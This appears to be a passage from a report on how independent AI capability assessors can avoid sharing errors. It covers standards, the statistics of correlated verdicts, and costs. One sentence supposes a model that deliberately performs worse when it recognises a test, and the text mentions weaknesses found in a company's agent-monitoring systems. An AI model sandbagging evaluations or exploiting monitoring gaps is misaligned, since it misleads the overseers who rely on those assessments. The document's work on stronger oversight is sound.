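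Nearly all of METR's objections concerned reasoning: what survey answers can show, whether ruling out full automation is enough, and whether 1.97 should count as two. An assessor can raise all of these objections and still rely on the same benchmark scores. METR and Anthropic put the acceleration at almost the same figure, and both took it from Anthropic's records. Google measured its own progress separately and found no significant acceleration. Until someone measures Anthropic's progress without relying on the company's own scores, METR's and Anthropic's estimates together provide little more evidence of the company's pace than one of them would alone.

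## What independent assessment would require, and what it would cost

Asking what two assessors share is more useful than asking whether they are independent. An outside group that measured Anthropic's progress without the company's scores would remove one common source of error, but it could still repeat METR's mistakes if it used METR's tasks or testing software, or hired people with the same background as METR's staff.

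### What assessors would have to keep separate

The table lists eight things that two assessors could keep separate.

| What is separate | Common source it removes | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Task authors | Faulty or leaked tasks, one group's idea of which work matters | UK institute's cyber tasks, Remote Labor Index |
| Human baselines | One group's choice of people, its habits in estimating long tasks | UK institute's timings, for about a third of its cyber tasks |
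| Measure of difficulty | The assumption that work which takes people longer is harder for AI | Epoch AI's index, which infers difficulty from models' scores |
| Scaffolds and graders | Bugs in testing software, faults in automatic marking | METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect, the maintainers' review |
| Statistical model | The shape of the curve and other choices in fitting it | Nguyen and Fithian, ErnestScribbler |
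| Staff training | Assumptions that people in AI safety share | Hall and Myers, in political science |
| Funders | One funder's influence over several assessors | Partial: METR refuses AI companies' money, but its donors support other groups too |
| Access | One company's power over what every assessor sees | Draft EU rules |

None of the verdicts described so far meets all eight requirements, and several of the examples meet a requirement only partly. Nguyen and Fithian, for instance, changed the statistical model but kept METR's data, so they could find faults in the fitted curve but not in the human completion times.

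Keeping grading independent is becoming harder because assessors now use AI for some of their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had to leave much of their analysis of the OpenAI incident to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Two assessors who used the same model to mark answers or read logs could make the same mistakes even if they had written separate tasks.

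Shared access to a model can lead several assessors to make the same error, even if the company withholds nothing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on its use. If the company set up that connection badly, the model could perform worse than usual in all of their tests.

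Most evaluators' access depends on the goodwill of the company they are assessing. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but they could change their minds. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU has drafted stronger powers. The draft that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would let the European Commission examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers it runs on.

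In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) propose a useful test of who controls an evaluator's resources. The evaluator controls them if the provider can't withdraw them at will during the funded period. By this test, METR would control a fixed grant but would not fully control the free tokens it receives from AI companies.

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by a ten-member international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Such work can improve a test, but a report with ten institutes' names on it may contain only one or two separate sets of measurements.

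### What the standards ask for

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, says it mainly requires evaluators to have enough access and resources, limit and disclose conflicts of interest, control their own methods and conclusions, and explain how they got their results. It also bars developers from redacting a finding because it is unfavourable. These rules protect an evaluator from the developer, but two evaluators could follow all of them and still use the same faulty task.

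Industry guidance puts more emphasis on method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists methodological independence as a benefit of outside assessment, and notes that agreement between independent parties who used different methods strengthens confidence in a model's safety. But it does not specify how different the methods should be, and it recommends developing shared frameworks and benchmarks, which would make assessors' methods more alike.

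*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out detailed rules to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. For example, lead auditors should own no shares in those companies, and audit firms should not depend too heavily on one client. The paper also recommends a large and diverse pool of auditors, partly to encourage "pluralism in methods" and avoid a single point of failure. It therefore calls for assessors to be independent of one another, but offers no way to check whether they are. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, so some assessors are helping to write the rules for assessment.

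*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a best-practice guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published it in 2026. The guide leaves out tests of AI agents, so it doesn't directly cover most autonomy assessments, and it contains no recommendation that evaluators be independent of one another.

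Some of the network's advice could make evaluators' errors more similar. The guide recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy, which is a sensible way to catch a badly configured model. But suppose a model's true score is 50% and the developer published 60% because of a bug in its test. An evaluator who gets 50% will look for mistakes and may adjust the settings until the score rises. Another who gets 60% by luck will have no reason to look. Both may then publish scores close to the developer's incorrect 60%. Evaluators could avoid this by settling on their procedure before they see the developer's scores, or by checking just as hard when the scores match.

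Among the proposals, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* comes closest to requiring a second opinion. It would set aside money for repeat assessments that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block. A panel with no part in the original work would review disputed findings, but it could still use the same method. A standards body would also approve testing methods, so a fault in an approved method could affect every evaluator who uses it.

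### Comparability against variety

Assessors have good reasons to use the same methods. When assessors using different methods disagree, someone has to find out why, and the cause may be uninteresting. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a lengthy investigation that traced one discrepancy to different testing software. Common methods also make an assessor's work easier for outsiders to repeat. The US standards organisation ANSI (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now has a programme that tests models on the same data with the same measures, and keeps that data out of the models' training.

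Whether a shared error does harm depends on what people want to know. The error tends to cancel out when they subtract one result from another, but not when they average the two. If two results have errors with variance σ² and correlation r:

variance of the difference = 2σ² × (1 − r)

variance of the average = (σ²/2) × (1 + r)

If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, the variance of the difference is 0.8σ², compared with 2σ² if they were unrelated. The variance of the average is also 0.8σ², compared with 0.5σ² for unrelated errors. Shared tasks are therefore better than separate ones for finding out which of two models is more capable, but worse for finding out whether a model is below a threshold. They help only partly in measuring trends, because some shared errors cancel out and others don't.

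Assessors can get some of both benefits by sharing only part of their task suites. Suppose six assessors each use 100 tasks, of which 40 are common to all six and 60 are private. If the choice of tasks is the only source of error, r is 0.4 and the average of their scores is as precise as the average from two independent assessors. If they also publish their results for each task, anyone can pool the 400 different tasks, counting each shared task once, and get a result as precise as four independent assessors would give.

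The shared tasks also help explain disagreements. If two assessors get different scores on those 40 tasks, the cause must be luck or a difference in how they ran or marked the test. If their scores match on the shared tasks but differ on the private ones, the choice of tasks is the more likely cause. SecureBio already uses private tasks to look for signs that its other tasks have leaked. It checks whether models do better on those than on the tasks it has shown to nobody outside the organisation.

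Recording predictions before a test makes it harder for assessors to adjust their answers to match one another's. An assessor would write down the method, the expected result and what would count as crossing a threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* and the network's guide recommend such plans, and the network suggests drafting the report before the model arrives. If the plan has to change during testing, the assessor can record why and report any unplanned findings separately.

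When people judge a model's work, a second group can mark a sample without knowing which model produced it or how the first group judged it. METR's own staff judged the evaluation designs in its November tests. Outsiders could judge the same designs without running any model, which would test METR's standards at little cost. The organiser could also mix in a few designs with known flaws. Forensic laboratories similarly hide test cases in routine work so that examiners don't know when they are being tested.

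People who expect different results can also design a study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. A critic such as Ramez Naam, who thinks METR's chart greatly overstates AI's usefulness, could work with someone at METR. They would agree on a set of ordinary company jobs and on who should time and mark them, and each would state what they expect to find. Each would have a reason to look for faults that favour the other's view, but both could still miss the same fault.

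### One more assessor or a second method

Suppose an organisation can pay for one more assessment of the model from the earlier example. Six assessors have already judged the model to be below the threshold, using a method with a 20% chance of failing. Someone who started at even odds is now 74% confident that the model is below it.

The organisation could pay a seventh assessor to use the same method. There is a 94% chance that the seventh would agree with the others, and confidence would then fall slightly, to 72%, because unanimity suggests that the method may have failed. As before, a dissent would matter a great deal only if a failed method never produces dissent.

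Another option is to pay for a cruder method that doesn't share the fault. Suppose this method gives a verdict of "below" for 80% of models below the threshold and 50% of those above it. On its own, such a verdict multiplies the odds that a model is below the threshold by only 1.6, compared with 3 for the same verdict from one of the original assessors.

| Last verdict | Multiplies the odds by | Confidence that the model is below |
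|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
| Same method, "below" | 0.92 | 72% |
| Second method, "below" | 1.6 | 82% |
| Second method, "above" | 0.4 | 53% |

The second method is the better choice, although it is much less accurate. If a company required 80% confidence before releasing a model, the second method could change its decision, while a seventh agreeing verdict could not. This depends on the second method not failing for the same reason as the first, and a model that deliberately did worse whenever it recognised a test could make both fail.

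For numerical estimates, a second method can be even cruder. The outsider in the earlier example had a typical error twice the insiders', but would improve the combined estimate more than a seventh insider would as long as that error stayed below about 6.8 times theirs. If it were three times theirs, the best weight for the outsider's estimate would be about 7%. Counting it equally with the other six, at 14%, would make the combined estimate slightly worse than leaving it out.

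### How to measure dependence

The value of r in these calculations is invented. Estimating it would require assessors to publish more, most usefully the result of every run on every task, with private tasks identified only by a code if necessary. If someone later found a faulty task, readers could remove it from every assessment that used it and see which verdicts changed.

Once the truth is known, researchers can compare the assessors' errors directly. They should be careful with the ordinary correlation, which subtracts each assessor's average error before comparing them. Suppose two assessors have overestimated the time horizons of four models by these amounts, measured in doublings:

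| Model | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The ordinary correlation between these errors is exactly 0, although both assessors think every model's horizon is about twice as long as it really is. The right measure here is the average product of their errors divided by the average squared error:

(1.44 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 0.64) / (1.44 + 0.64 + 1.44 + 0.64) = 4.00/4.16 ≈ 0.96

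The two are therefore worth about 1.02 independent assessors. The ordinary correlation would have made them look like two.

A reliable estimate also takes many cases. If researchers compared two assessors' errors on 20 models and found an ordinary correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Six assessors with correlations in that range could be equivalent to as many as about 3 independent assessors or as few as 1.2. Comparing errors on single tasks would give far more data, but it could not show whether the assessors made the same mistake when they drew a verdict from the test scores.

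Until such measurements exist, assessors could at least state which sources each verdict shares with others. METR, for example, could have included a short list with its verdict on Mythos 5.1 showing which evidence Anthropic had also used, which evidence Anthropic had supplied, and which tests METR had run itself. SecureBio has promised to do part of this by disclosing which of its tests are private, shared with collaborators, or public.

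### What it would cost

Separate human baselines need a lot of expert time, but a useful check would be fairly cheap. METR had only estimates of how long people would take on 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If those 26 tasks take 16 hours on average, having two people attempt each one would take 832 hours. At $150 an hour, METR's rate in its first developer trial, that would cost about $125,000. Barry's figures for the errors in timings and estimates imply that, if most attempts succeeded, this check would have about an 80% chance of showing whether experts overestimate long tasks by a factor of two.

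Baselines for newer models would cost much more. Four attempts at each of 40 week-long tasks would take 6,400 hours and cost $960,000. If each task took a working month, the baselines would cost about $4 million. New suites also go out of date quickly. If a suite took six months to build and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons would triple before it was ready.

Some private tasks are expensive for other reasons. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished weaknesses. Information about one such weakness can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 could cost $1 million to $2 million. Criminals and hostile governments also buy this information, so the evaluator would have to guard it.

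Skilled staff are scarce as well. A commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that most expertise in the safety of leading AI models is inside the companies that build them. METR advertises base salaries competitive with top AI companies on its *Careers* page. The Decoder reported that AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. Some of AVERI's donors work at leading AI companies, so a new organisation does not necessarily have new sources of money.

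Hiring from other fields would widen the pool of assessors and make shared assumptions less likely, but the new staff would need training. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving people who have recently left an AI company a narrow technical role and having someone else lead the audit. Similarly, a statistician or aviation safety engineer could lead the assessment while AI specialists run the models.

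Giving evaluators access takes companies' time and adds to their security risks. When METR tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents in March 2026, one person spent three weeks on the work and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, where they could not query the model involved in the incident. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. Companies would have to vet the evaluators, supervise them and keep them away from unrelated secrets, and every additional team would add to this work. Standard contracts and a permanent contact person at the company would reduce it.

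Testing time is also short. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, instead of weeks. An assessor with so little time will probably reuse existing tasks and software. Assessors have to build a separate method between releases, when no company is waiting for a verdict and there may be nobody to pay for the work.

Several proposals would have the companies pay through a common fund because, as Tech Policy Press argues, philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. *Key Institutional Considerations* would make the payments compulsory and let a separate administrator choose the assessors, just as US drug companies pay fees for government review of their products but don't choose the reviewer. This would remove the company's influence over who assesses it. But if one administrator chose every assessor, that administrator's idea of a good method could become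 a new source of common error. The fund could reduce this risk by having two groups choose assessors separately and by reserving some money for methods no current assessor uses.
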